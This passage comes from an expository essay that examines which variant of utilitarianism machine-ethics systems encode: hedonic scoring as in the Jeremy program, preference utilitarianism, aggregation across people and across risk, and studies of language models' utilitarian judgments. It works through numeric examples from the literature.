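# Which utilitarianism machine ethics encodes: pleasure, preferences, rules, priority to the worse off, and risk

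## What a utilitarian module computes and what it must fix

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build machines whose decisions are morally acceptable. These machines may be robots that look after the elderly, self-driving cars, or programs that only advise a human. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 such systems and classified them partly by how they acquire their ethics. A bottom-up system learns it from labelled examples or rewards. For a top-down system, people translate existing moral knowledge, typically a philosophical theory, into instructions a computer can follow. Hybrid systems combine both approaches.

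Utilitarianism suits a top-down approach because it already looks like a calculation. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the British philosophers who gave the theory its classic form, held that right conduct is whatever produces the greatest happiness, counting everybody's happiness. Many later utilitarians refer instead to welfare, meaning how well a person's life or experience goes, and disagree about what it consists in. A utilitarian module is the part of a machine-ethics system that scores the available actions by their effects on welfare and returns either the action to take or a label of permissible or impermissible for each action.

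The designer of a utilitarian machine supplies the function it maximises and decides how it calculates consequences, as Bench-Capon (2019) points out in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*. So the designer answers any question that utilitarianism leaves open, sometimes without noticing.

### From a situation to a verdict

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) illustrates the whole procedure with a robot police officer that sees a hitman aiming a gun at a victim. The module then goes through six steps.

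1. List the actions. The robot can shoot at the hitman or hold its fire.
2. Predict the outcomes. Each of the two people can end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine combined outcomes, and every outcome needs a probability under each action. If the robot shoots, Hibbard puts 70% on a dead hitman and an unhurt victim. If it holds its fire the hitman is always unhurt, and the victim dies with probability 70%, is wounded with 20% and escapes with 10%.
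3. Give each person a welfare number in each outcome. The simplest scale is 0 for dead, 0.5 for wounded and 1 for unhurt.
4. Combine across people. A dead hitman and an unhurt victim make 0 + 1 = 1.
5. Combine across outcomes. Multiply each outcome's total by its probability and add the results. Shooting comes to 1.105 and holding fire to 1.2.
6. Turn the scores into a verdict. Holding fire scores higher, so the module picks it, or labels shooting impermissible.

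Hibbard's own robot shoots, on exactly the same probabilities, because he fills in steps 3 and 4 differently.

Written as a formula, the plain version is:

V(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) × [w₁(s) + w₂(s) + … + wₙ(s)]

Here a is an action, s is a possible outcome, p(s | a) is the probability of s if the machine does a, and w₁(s) to wₙ(s) are the welfare levels of persons 1 to n in s. The module picks the action with the largest V.

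Each part of this carries an assumption. If nobody entered "shout a warning" in the list of actions, the module cannot recommend it, however good it would be. Likewise, the calculation above lists only two people, so it gives no weight to bystanders or to anyone the hitman is paid to kill next month.

Using probabilities assumes that an action should be judged by its expected results rather than its actual ones. Bench-Capon notes that philosophers disagree about this. A machine that has to choose in advance has no real alternative, but it needs a source for the probabilities, and Hibbard adds that a system without the experience to estimate them should not make serious decisions. Designers must also decide how far ahead the machine should look. Hibbard's general formula for an agent multiplies utility n steps in the future by γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1, which keeps an endless sum finite.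 With γ at 0.9, a person's welfare ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as the same welfare today. A utilitarian who thinks that everyone counts equally would want a reason for this discount.

Using the welfare numbers requires assuming that one scale fits everybody, so that a 0.5 for the hitman means the same amount of welfare as a 0.5 for the victim. It also requires deciding what the scale measures. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, found that every ethical principle in their review, utilitarian or otherwise, needed some definition of welfare before it could go into a machine. The candidates they list include pleasure, satisfied preferences, income, and the ability to do certain things, which do not always give the same result. Tolmeijer and colleagues likewise point out that the result can change with the choice of health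 measure, such as the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies years of life by a score for their quality.

Then the module computes two sums, one across people and one across outcomes. Adding across people assumes that only the total matters, so that 10 for one person and 0 for another is exactly as good as 5 each. Prioritarians deny this because they hold that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. Adding across outcomes assumes that a coin toss between a total of 10 and a total of 0 is exactly as good as a certain 5. Defenders of risk-weighted utility deny this, since their rule can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. The arithmetic is similar but the assumptions are separate, since someone can care about inequality and be indifferent to risk, or the reverse.

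Finally, picking the option with the largest V assumes that only the best option is acceptable, however small the margin. The module rejects a V of 1.105 in favor of 1.2 just as it would reject 1 in favor of 100.

The formula also scores single actions, as act utilitarianism does. Under act utilitarianism, an act is right if no available alternative has better overall consequences. Under rule utilitarianism, an act is right if it is allowed by the set of rules whose general adoption has the best consequences. A rule-utilitarian module would therefore have to score sets of rules first and then check whether the best set allows the act.

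### Utility without utilitarianism

Programmers often call any number that a machine maximises "utility", which makes it easy to call the machine utilitarian. Hibbard does this in a chapter that argues for "utilitarian ethics for AI", mainly on the basis of a mathematical result about preferences.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The theorem uses four conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries. The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good (completeness). If it prefers K to L and L to M, it prefers K to M (transitivity). If it ranks L between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good to it as L (continuity). If it prefers M to L, it still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery (independence).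 The preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted sum of those numbers.

The four conditions don't mention welfare, so an agent that wanted as many people as possible to suffer could meet all of them. Hibbard observes that a utility function can also encode an ethics of rules, by scoring each possible history on how many rules the agent breaks and how serious the breaches are. The theorem therefore cannot serve as an argument for utilitarianism in the philosophers' sense, because having a utility function shows only that an agent's preferences are consistent. Utilitarianism adds that the function's numbers measure how well people's lives go and that everyone's welfare counts the same.

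The theorem does not provide a way to sum utilities across people either. It fixes one agent's numbers only up to a choice of zero and unit, so multiplying all of them by ten represents the same preferences. This is harmless for one agent, but when two people's numbers are added, whoever happens to be given the larger scale counts for more.

Hibbard's robot shows how the second claim, equal counting, can affect a verdict. Hibbard assigns one value to each of the nine combined outcomes, from 0 (both dead) to 1 (both unhurt), rather than giving each person a welfare number. But each value is the sum of a part for the victim (0, 0.4 or 0.8) and a part for the hitman (0, 0.1 or 0.2), so the victim counts four times as much as the hitman.

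| | Shoot | Hold fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim's expected welfare (0, 0.5 or 1) | 0.905 | 0.200 |
| Hitman's expected welfare (0, 0.5 or 1) | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Plain sum, both count equally | 1.105 | 1.200 |
| Hibbard's values, victim counts fourfold | 0.764 | 0.360 |

If the two count equally, the hitman loses slightly more from the shot (0.8) than the victim gains (0.705), so the verdict changes to not shooting. The result is close, since shooting would win again if the victim counted for a little over 1.13 times as much as the hitman. Most people will agree with Hibbard's robot, and a utilitarian probably can too, but for a different reason. Once the calculation includes the hitman's future victims and the deterrent effect on other hitmen, shooting may well win without giving anyone's welfare less weight. Hibbard offers his table only as one way of assigning values, but the life-and-death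 calculation based on it isn't utilitarian, even though it uses expected utility and appears in a chapter that recommends utilitarian ethics.

### Combining values and combining over uncertainty

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give the two sums in the formula separate names and separate definitions. Value aggregation combines several morally relevant values, such as the welfare of several people, into one. Uncertainty aggregation combines the evaluations an action would get in the different situations the machine might be in. (They also discuss choice aggregation, which turns people's rankings of the options into a collective choice, as a vote does. A utilitarian module adds up welfare and holds no vote.)

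They set four conditions for value aggregation. If there is only one value, the result is that value. Adding a neutral value does not change the result. Adding a positive value raises the result. Raising one value while the others stay the same never lowers the result.

The paper describes these conditions as minimal and widely accepted, but of the ordinary aggregation functions it gives as examples (the maximum, the minimum, the sum and the average), only the sum satisfies them. Take two people with welfare 4 and 2, whose average is 3. Adding a third person with welfare 1, a mildly good life, should raise the total value, but the average drops to about 2.3, the minimum drops from 2 to 1, and the maximum stays at 4. A designer who accepts the conditions therefore rejects average utilitarianism, along with maximin over people, which judges an outcome by its worst-off person. Rejecting the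 average matters in practice only when the actions differ in how many people are counted, because the average and the sum always rank outcomes alike for a fixed group. Prioritarianism can be made to fit, at least for welfare numbers of zero and up, by adding the square roots of everyone's welfare and squaring the result.

Baum and Slavkovik also suggest that a scale of moral values might run from 0 to 1, but the four conditions contradict each other on such a scale. One person at 1 gives a result of 1, and adding a second happy person must raise the result, but 1 is already the maximum. A module that limits every score to a fixed range therefore cannot satisfy all four conditions.

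They leave a fifth condition, anonymity, optional. It requires that shuffling the values among positions make no difference, and they don't insist on it because how compelling it is depends on what the values stand for. When the values are different people's welfare, a utilitarian must require anonymity, because it expresses "everyone counts equally" in this framework. Hibbard's weighting, with the victim first at full weight and the hitman second at a quarter, meets all four required conditions but fails anonymity.

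Baum and Slavkovik treat uncertainty differently. They define uncertainty aggregation as a probability-weighted sum and set no general conditions that other methods could meet, though they allow that other approaches may exist. Their definitions therefore leave room for a designer to favour the worse off, but not to add extra caution about bad outcomes. The sum can also cover uncertainty about morality itself by including several moral theories, each weighted by its credence. A purely utilitarian module is the special case in which utilitarianism gets all the credence.

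They also separate evaluation, which scores each option, from assessment, which sorts the options into permissible and impermissible, and decision, which selects among the permissible ones. Their running example is a content-moderation program that must decide whether to censor the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. If censoring scores 3 and leaving the post up scores 4, both are permissible under a rule that accepts any positive score, but censoring is impermissible under a rule that accepts only the highest. A designer who has settled everything about welfare and probability must therefore still choose which scores make an option permissible.

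### What builders have chosen so far

Builders of utilitarian modules have mostly chosen act utilitarianism. In a survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each system's ethics. They put nine papers in the purely consequentialist group (judging acts by their results alone) and fifteen in the deontological group (judging acts by rules and duties). Nearly all the consequentialist systems judged single acts, so the survey dropped the distinction between act and rule utilitarianism from its classification.

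Little had changed five years later. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists seven works under act utilitarianism, including Jeremy, an early program that adds up pleasure. It lists one under rule utilitarianism, a logic-based framework by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), which is also among the seven. The survey is meant to be representative, not exhaustive, so the exact ratio means little, but there is no sign of a move towards rules.

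Zhong and colleagues report that some of these works never specify how to determine utility. Others base it on health or on the number of deaths, as the HERA system of Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel does in life-and-death dilemmas. Many add up the utilities of everyone affected. Zhong and colleagues identify one exception, a 2024 framework by Limarga and co-authors that offers several ways to combine values over a whole plan of action but also leaves open what the values measure.

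Even the surveys use the vocabulary loosely. Zhong and colleagues describe act utilitarianism as choosing the best overall outcome "for the majority involved", which is a different theory. If three people gain 1 each and two people lose 5 each, the majority is better off but the total falls by 7, so a utilitarian module should reject that action. Woodgate and Ajmeri complain that many papers refer to "consequentialism" without saying which kind.

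In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, the label can mean even less. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that most of the papers they reviewed never state their ethics explicitly. As a working rule, they counted a paper as consequentialist if it did not mention encoding rules or norms, though they also had groups for virtue ethics, values taken from human experts, and a handful of unspecified cases. By that rule, a paper can be classed as consequentialist even if its authors never decided whose welfare the reward measures, or whether it measures welfare at all.

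## Pleasure and pain as the measure

Hedonism is the view that a person's welfare is the pleasure in their life minus the pain. Bentham held this view, and his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists seven things to check when estimating the value of a pleasure or pain. Philosophers now call this list the hedonic calculus.

- Intensity: how strong the feeling is.
- Duration: how long it lasts.
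- Certainty: how likely it is to come about.
- Nearness (Bentham's word is "propinquity"): how soon it comes.
- Fecundity: how likely a pleasure is to lead to more pleasures, or a pain to more pains.
- Purity: how likely a pleasure is to come without pain in its wake, or the reverse.
- Extent: how many people it affects.

The list comes without a formula, so a programmer has to supply one. Course notes from Lander University distinguish intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, which describe the pleasure itself, from fecundity and purity, which describe the act or event behind it. If a machine predicts every later pleasure and pain and scores each one, scoring fecundity and purity as well would count the same feelings twice. Extent doesn't need its own score either if the machine adds up the scores of everyone affected.

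That leaves intensity × duration × probability for each feeling, perhaps with a discount for delay. For the sake of argument, lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2008) divide this product by the delay, so a massage two years away is worth half as much as one a year away.

### Jeremy

The best-known program built on this idea is Jeremy, created by the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen. It dates to a 2004 workshop, according to the project's website, Machine Ethics. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that they started with hedonistic act utilitarianism because it is the only theory clearly intended to make ethics computable.

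Jeremy only advises. The user describes an action, names a person it affects, and picks two labels. One says how the action will feel to that person, and the other says how likely that feeling is. The user repeats this for every affected person and every action under consideration. Jeremy then turns the labels into numbers:

| Feeling | Number | Likelihood | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very pleasurable | 2 | Very likely | 0.8 |
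| Somewhat pleasurable | 1 | Somewhat likely | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | Not very likely | 0.2 |
| Somewhat displeasurable | −1 | | |
| Very displeasurable | −2 | | |

It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it displays all of them, since they are equally correct under the theory.

Jeremy uses three of Bentham's seven items (intensity, certainty and extent) and has no input for duration, nearness, fecundity or purity. The Andersons' general statement of the method multiplies by duration, for example in days, so leaving duration out of Jeremy looks like a simplification rather than a point of doctrine.

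Leaving out duration is much harder to defend than leaving out nearness, which only means not discounting future welfare. A sore arm after a vaccination and a lifelong backache can both be entered as "somewhat displeasurable" and count as −1, although the backache involves thousands of times more pain. The user can compensate by choosing a stronger label, but there is only one. The user also has to account for fecundity and purity, because each person gets a single feeling per action. For example, the user has to weigh a pleasant evening against the hangover before entering the feeling.

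The likelihood scale is also inaccurate at both ends. A pain that is certain to happen is weighted by 0.8, as if it had a one-in-five chance of not happening. A one-in-a-million risk of agony, if the user enters it at all, counts as 0.2 × −2 = −0.4, so two people facing that risk cancel out one person's very likely mild pleasure.

### The same feelings with a different coding

Suppose the residents of a building ask Jeremy whether to hold a party. One neighbour, a nurse on early shifts, will very likely be very displeased. Five others are somewhat likely to be somewhat pleased. The nurse's expected displeasure is 0.8 × −2 = −1.6, and the other five's combined expected pleasure is 5 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, for a total of +0.9. Without a party, everyone scores 0, so Jeremy recommends holding it.

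Now change what "very displeasurable" is worth and leave everything else alone.

| Value of "very displeasurable" | Nurse | Five others | Net | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 (Jeremy's own) | −1.6 | +2.5 | +0.9 | Party |
| −3 | −2.4 | +2.5 | +0.1 | Party |
| −4 | −3.2 | +2.5 | −0.7 | No party |

The verdict changes once the nurse's score drops just below −3.1, even though nobody's feelings have changed. Jeremy's labels only establish that "very displeasurable" is worse than "somewhat displeasurable", and the programmers added the claim that it is exactly twice as bad. There is a decent case for a lower number, since this one label covers everything from a ruined night to torture. The likelihood labels have the same weakness. If "somewhat likely" stood for 0.3 instead of 0.5, the five would contribute only 1.5 and the party would lose even with the nurse at −2.

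Some verdicts stay the same when the feeling labels are coded with different numbers. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes no verdict. With twenty pleased neighbours instead of five, the party wins unless "very displeasurable" is scored below −12.5. If one action is at least as pleasant as another for every person, at the same likelihoods, any coding that keeps the labels in order will rank it at least as high. A cautious user could run each case under several codings and rely only on the verdicts that don't change.

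### Can anyone compare two people's pleasures?

Gips's *Towards the Ethical Robot*, an early sketch of ethical machines, puts all of a consequence-based robot's ethics in one function that evaluates situations. Many such functions measure how much pleasure each person gets and add up the amounts. Critics of hedonism object that nobody can measure pleasure this way, because nobody can compare one person's feelings with another's.

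In the party case, this objection is the coding problem again. If the nurse feels things twice as strongly as the typical person the label describes, her displeasure should count as −4 and the party should not happen. Jeremy has one user rate everybody, which keeps the meaning of the words constant within a case but doesn't make the ratings true.

The usual reply is that people make rough comparisons all the time and get many of them right. Anyone can tell that a broken leg hurts one child more than a stubbed toe hurts another. This seems correct, and rough comparisons are enough for the case with twenty neighbours, but they are too imprecise to support a margin of 0.9 on a five-step scale.

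### Mill's higher pleasures

Mill accepted that welfare is pleasure but denied that only the amount counts. He thought some pleasures, mainly those of the intellect, are better in kind, and that we can tell which are better by what people who know both kinds well choose. The textbook chapter *Utilitarianism*, in Ethics for A-Level, calls this "qualitative" utilitarianism.

A programmer would have to decide how much better the higher pleasures are. If they are better by some finite factor, the module needs one more multiplier, and an hour of poetry might count as three hours of sunbathing. But Mill also wrote that competent judges would not give up the higher pleasure for any quantity of the lower, which no finite multiplier can represent. The module would have to compare totals of higher pleasure first and use lower pleasures only to break ties. When outcomes are uncertain, it would give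 the bizarre advice to choose a one-in-a-million chance that one more person enjoys a sonnet over a certain good meal for everyone in the country.

Bentham's defenders can reply that poetry beats sunbathing on quantity of pleasure alone, because a taste for poetry lasts for decades and leads to other pleasures. They may well be right, but Jeremy has no input for duration or for fecundity, Bentham's term for a pleasure's tendency to lead to others.

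### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a different argument against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making friends. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, even if life in the tank would be far more pleasant. If they are right to refuse, pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well.

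Pressbooks' *Utilitarianism* suggests that a hedonist can reply that our suspicion of the experience machine may be misplaced, since nobody inside would notice anything wrong, or accept that we should plug in and call refusal irrational. People could also refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. If you would hesitate to unplug after learning that you had been in the machine all along, your objection was probably to the change rather than to the machine.

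Another reply changes what counts as pleasure. LibreTexts' *Utilitarianism* describes Fred Feldman's attitudinal hedonism, which counts psychological pleasures, such as enjoying a book, as well as bodily ones. An attitude is about something, such as being pleased that one has written a novel, so a hedonist can give the pleasure more weight when that thing is true. This answers the tank objection, but it requires a machine to check facts about the world as well as feelings.

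Jeremy as built would recommend plugging into the experience machine. The user would enter "very pleasurable" and "very likely", and the person's wish to stay in the real world would count only as a passing displeasure. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* adds more ordinary cases in which pleasure and preference conflict, such as a monk who chooses to fast for two weeks, or a person who would rather stay grumpy than become cheerful. Preference accounts of welfare imply that the monk is better off fasting. An everyday case for a machine is the comforting lie. An adviser that scores only pleasantness would have no reason not to falsely tell a patient that the test results are fine, as long as the patient never finds out.

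### Why the Andersons moved on

Anderson and colleagues did not abandon Jeremy because of measurement. They judged hedonistic act utilitarianism to be consistent, complete and practical, and thought that a machine could follow it at least as well as a person given the same data. Their complaint was that it disagrees with what ethicists find intuitively right. It can violate someone's rights whenever that produces more net pleasure, and their example is killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. ("Important" is a distraction here, since the theory counts everyone's pleasure equally.)

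Recoding does not help with this example. If each death is rated very displeasurable and very likely, killing the one scores −1.6 and letting the five die scores −8, so killing is the better option. Changing the value of "very displeasurable" to −4 makes the scores −3.2 and −16, which doubles the gap in favor of killing. The intuition depends on the difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one, which cannot be represented by any number for how bad a death is.

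So Anderson and colleagues turned to W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher who proposed seven duties, each of which a stronger duty can override. Two of them, to do good and to avoid causing harm, come from the utilitarian principle. Anderson and colleagues hold that avoiding harm is the stronger of the two, which gives them the verdict they want. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, and they used machine learning to resolve them. Their next program, MedEthEx, which deals with patients who refuse treatment, learned a rule covering 18 possible cases from four training cases on which ethicists agreed. It still rates each duty on a five-step scale from −2 to +2, so the problem of turning words into numbers remains.

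A utilitarian can answer, as with Hibbard's robot, that the example leaves out wider effects, here fear and the loss of trust in hospitals. A bolder answer is that the intuition is wrong. The Andersons also argue, in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, that no theory with a single principle is generally accepted. That is true, but Ross's list isn't generally accepted either. The Andersons' method also needs agreement among ethicists to learn anything, so it helps least in contested cases. Other authors kept hedonism for machines, in a "satisficing" form that requires enough expected welfare rather than the most.

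### Learning pleasantness from ranked pairs

Jeremy depends on a user to rate every feeling. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tried to have a language model learn the ratings from examples. Their paper, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, commonsense morality and utilitarianism. The models they trained are long obsolete, but the utilitarian part of the dataset clearly shows what a learned pleasure score does and does not measure.

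The researchers paid online workers to write pairs of short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant each is for the person in it, from the perspective of a typical American. In one pair somebody eats an apple that turns out to be sour, and in the other somebody eats a laundry detergent pod. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers threw out those with substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs. A model then learned to give each scenario s a score U(s). For a pair in which s₁ is the pleasanter scenario, training minimises

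−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the model gives both scenarios the same score, the penalty is 0.69. If the more pleasant one scores 2 points higher, the penalty falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the penalty rises to 2.13. Training to reduce this penalty over thousands of pairs pushes the scores into the same order as the workers' rankings.

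The best model ordered 81.9% of the ordinary test pairs correctly and 67.4% of a harder set, compared with 50% for guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues also examined the scores of another model, RoBERTa-large, and some were odd. It gave a half-full cup 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. It also scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and "Everyone on Earth died" above being in a severe car accident.

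More accurate models might remove these oddities, but their scores still wouldn't be utilitarian. The workers ranked scenarios for one person, so training never rewards a model for considering anyone else's pleasure. Hendrycks and colleagues report that RoBERTa-large gave a higher score to pulling the lever in a trolley problem, which leaves one person dead instead of three, than to not pulling it (−4.6 against −7.9). They call this consistent with utilitarianism. But under the labeling rule, the score measures how pleasant the scenario is for the narrator, who isn't on the tracks.

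A designer would need another source of information to run the model once for each affected person and add up the scores. If scenarios a, b and c are ordered from most to least pleasant, the designer would need that information to compare a policy that puts one person in a and another in c with a policy that puts both people in b.

| Scores for a, b, c | One in a, one in c | Both in b |
| --- | --- | --- |
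| 3, 2, 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 10, 2, 0 | 10 | 4 |

Both sets of scores rank every pair of scenarios identically, so both get full marks on the ETHICS test, but they recommend opposite policies. Hendrycks and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which would fix the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. But the theorem requires preferences among lotteries, and the workers ranked no lotteries, so their rankings fix only the order of the scores. The size of a gap mostly reflects how confidently the model predicts which scenario people would rank higher, and that is not the same as how much more pleasant the scenario is.

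### Testing language models for utilitarian judgment

Researchers now usually measure how utilitarian the answers of general-purpose chatbots are, and rarely train a model to be utilitarian. A common tool is the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which psychologists wrote for people. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements concern impartial beneficence, or helping everyone equally even when it requires personal sacrifice. The other four concern instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for the greater good. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reprints six of the nine statements, including that people have a duty to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure and that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

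In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave this scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024. They worded the instructions in six ways, including reversed scales, repeated every question ten times and averaged the answers. Five of the 30 results varied too much to use. The comparison group of ordinary people averaged 3.65 on beneficence and 3.31 on harm, both slightly below the neutral 4, towards disagreement.

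Nine of the eleven models with usable results on harm scored significantly below the human average. Ten of fourteen scored significantly above the human average on beneficence, though two of the larger models, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored below it, at about 3.1. Marraffini and colleagues describe the pattern as strong endorsement of beneficence and strong rejection of harm. "Strong" fits the results on harm better than those on beneficence, where several of the models said to endorse it averaged between 4.2 and 4.8, not far above neutral.

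Most of these models are not straightforward act utilitarians, since they don't score high on both parts of the scale. The scale also doesn't show which welfare measure a model's answers fit, because its statements mention lives saved, well-being and happiness more or less interchangeably. A hedonist and a preference utilitarian could give the same nine answers.

Models' answers also shift when they discuss dilemmas with each other. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate moral dilemmas alone, and then had copies of the same model discuss them in pairs or threes. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to help several, all six rated the harm more acceptable in a group, though GPT-4.1 did so only in threes. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

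In earlier research, human groups shifted in the same direction because they became more sensitive to consequences. The groups of models instead became either less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial, depending on the model. A model that is merely less sensitive to a rule against killing will give more "utilitarian" ratings without giving more weight to anyone's welfare.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of this. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on two classic cases. In the trolley case, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path. When the prompt just named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and mostly refused or gave no clear answer.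 When the prompt described the scenario in full, it answered yes 100% of the time. The shorter prompt had produced a yes 30% of the time nine days before the 14% result.

In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never produced a "yes" answer, under any wording. The reasoning models o3-mini and o3, which generate intermediate steps before a final answer, produced "yes" answers 71% and 43% of the time, respectively, when the prompt described the case.

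Both cases weigh one death against five. If nothing else is at stake, a module that adds up welfare gives the same verdict in both, so GPT-4o's rates of 100% and 0% can't come from such a sum alone, however welfare is measured. Himmelreich himself doubts that answering yes measures utilitarian commitment. In people, such answers may go along with selfish or even antisocial attitudes, roughly the opposite of impartial concern for everyone's good.

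Researchers can also get a utilitarian answer by framing the question in utilitarian terms. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on whether models' moral answers are consistent, includes a case about dividing library funds between busy branches and small ones. The paper classes its prompts as utilitarian because their language focuses on utility and efficiency. One model's answer was that, from a utilitarian perspective, funding the busy branches may be justifiable because it may maximise library usage and benefit more users. But Bentham would have asked how much pleasure each visit brings and how long it lasts, and a small branch could produce more pleasure overall if its few visitors have nowhere else to go.

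## Satisfied preferences as the measure

Preference utilitarianism still adds up everyone's welfare, but it defines a person's welfare as getting what they want, or what they would want if well informed, rather than as pleasure. The theory became common in the second half of the twentieth century, and its best-known defenders are R. M. Hare and Peter Singer.

Getting what you want is different from feeling satisfied. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied exactly when the thing preferred is the case, whether or not the person ever finds out. So someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get their wish in Nozick's experience machine, even if they are convinced they have written one.

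Preference utilitarians disagree about which preferences count. A man with a headache might reach for the pills on his bedside table, not knowing that they are his wife's blood-pressure tablets. Swallowing them satisfies his actual preference but not his informed one, because he wouldn't want them if he knew what they were. Idealised versions of the theory also correct for haste and bad reasoning, which matters for a smoker who knows the statistics and lights up anyway, but would quit after thinking it through calmly.

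### Choices as evidence

Programmers like preferences because, unlike pleasure, choices leave a record, such as purchases, clicks and answers to questions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that consistent choices can be represented by numbers. Much of machine learning relies on this idea, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Researchers treat people's choices as evidence of a utility function and look for the function that best explains them.

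People choose inconsistently, so the most common model adds noise. It makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, they choose at random. At β = 5, a person choosing between two options picks the better one about 73% of the time if its expected utility is higher by 0.2, and about 99% of the time if it is higher by 1.

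Choices alone can't show that people are even roughly rational. Somebody who always orders the fish may love fish, or may hate it and always choose what they want least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second possibility, so the designer has to assume it is false. Preferences are also sometimes incomplete, which violates the theorem's completeness condition. For example, a person deciding between a free country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may think neither is better, without thinking them equally good.

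A machine can observe only actual preferences, but informed and idealised preferences are more plausible accounts of welfare. To use those, the machine needs a model of what the person believes and how they would change their mind, and nobody can check that model against choices the person never made.

### "Nobody wants that"

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, gives the theory a complete mathematical definition. He makes the ethical case for it in a companion essay on the website Reducing Suffering, where he rejects hedonism because he thinks pleasure and pain cannot be defined for arbitrary agents without falling back on preferences.

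In his main positive argument, Oesterheld considers a powerful machine that applies one moral principle to the letter. Critics usually object to such proposals by pointing to some terrible result that nobody wants. He answers that if nobody wants it, a preference-utilitarian machine won't do it. If people don't want hospitals to kill one patient and use the organs to save several others, the machine counts those preferences and leaves the patient alone. If people don't want a machine that calculates consequences at all, it might even have to behave as though it followed fixed rules.

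Measuring utility by satisfied preferences is a good answer to objections about results that nobody wants, such as a world so pleasant that everyone is bored. But most of the famous objections to utilitarianism involve something that some people want very much. If killing one person would provide organs for several patients, those patients still want to live. The machine has to weigh their wishes against everyone else's, and the total could still favour the killing. The answer also depends heavily on how a preference is defined, which is the subject of Oesterheld's paper.

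### Finding preferences in a physical world

Most formal versions of utilitarianism begin with a list of people and a utility for each, which Jeremy's user types in. Oesterheld objects that the physical world contains no such list, only matter following laws, so a full definition must say which objects count and what each wants.

He works with a toy universe called a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that are each in one of a few states, such as black or white. A fixed rule determines the next state of all the cells from their current state. A structure is any pattern on any finite set of cells, so a person in such a universe would be a very large structure. A history, h, is the whole sequence of states from the beginning onwards, and a utility function, u, assigns a number to every possible history.

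For each structure, Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable it is that u is its goal:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

Here str@i means that the structure exists at time step i. P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before looking at the structure, and is higher for simpler goals. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure there. P(str@i) is the average of that probability over all goals, weighted by their plausibility. The idea reverses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent.

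As an example with invented numbers, suppose a thermostat has only two candidate goals, keeping the room at 20°C (plausibility 0.1) and not caring about anything (0.9). Someone who wanted a room at 20°C would choose the thermostat's exact arrangement of matter with probability one in a thousand, and someone who didn't care would choose it with probability one in a million. The theorem then gives the temperature goal a probability of 99%. For a rock, which is useless for heating, the first probability might be one in a billion, which gives the temperature goal a probability of about 0.01%.

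A structure's welfare is the average of all utility functions, weighted by these probabilities:

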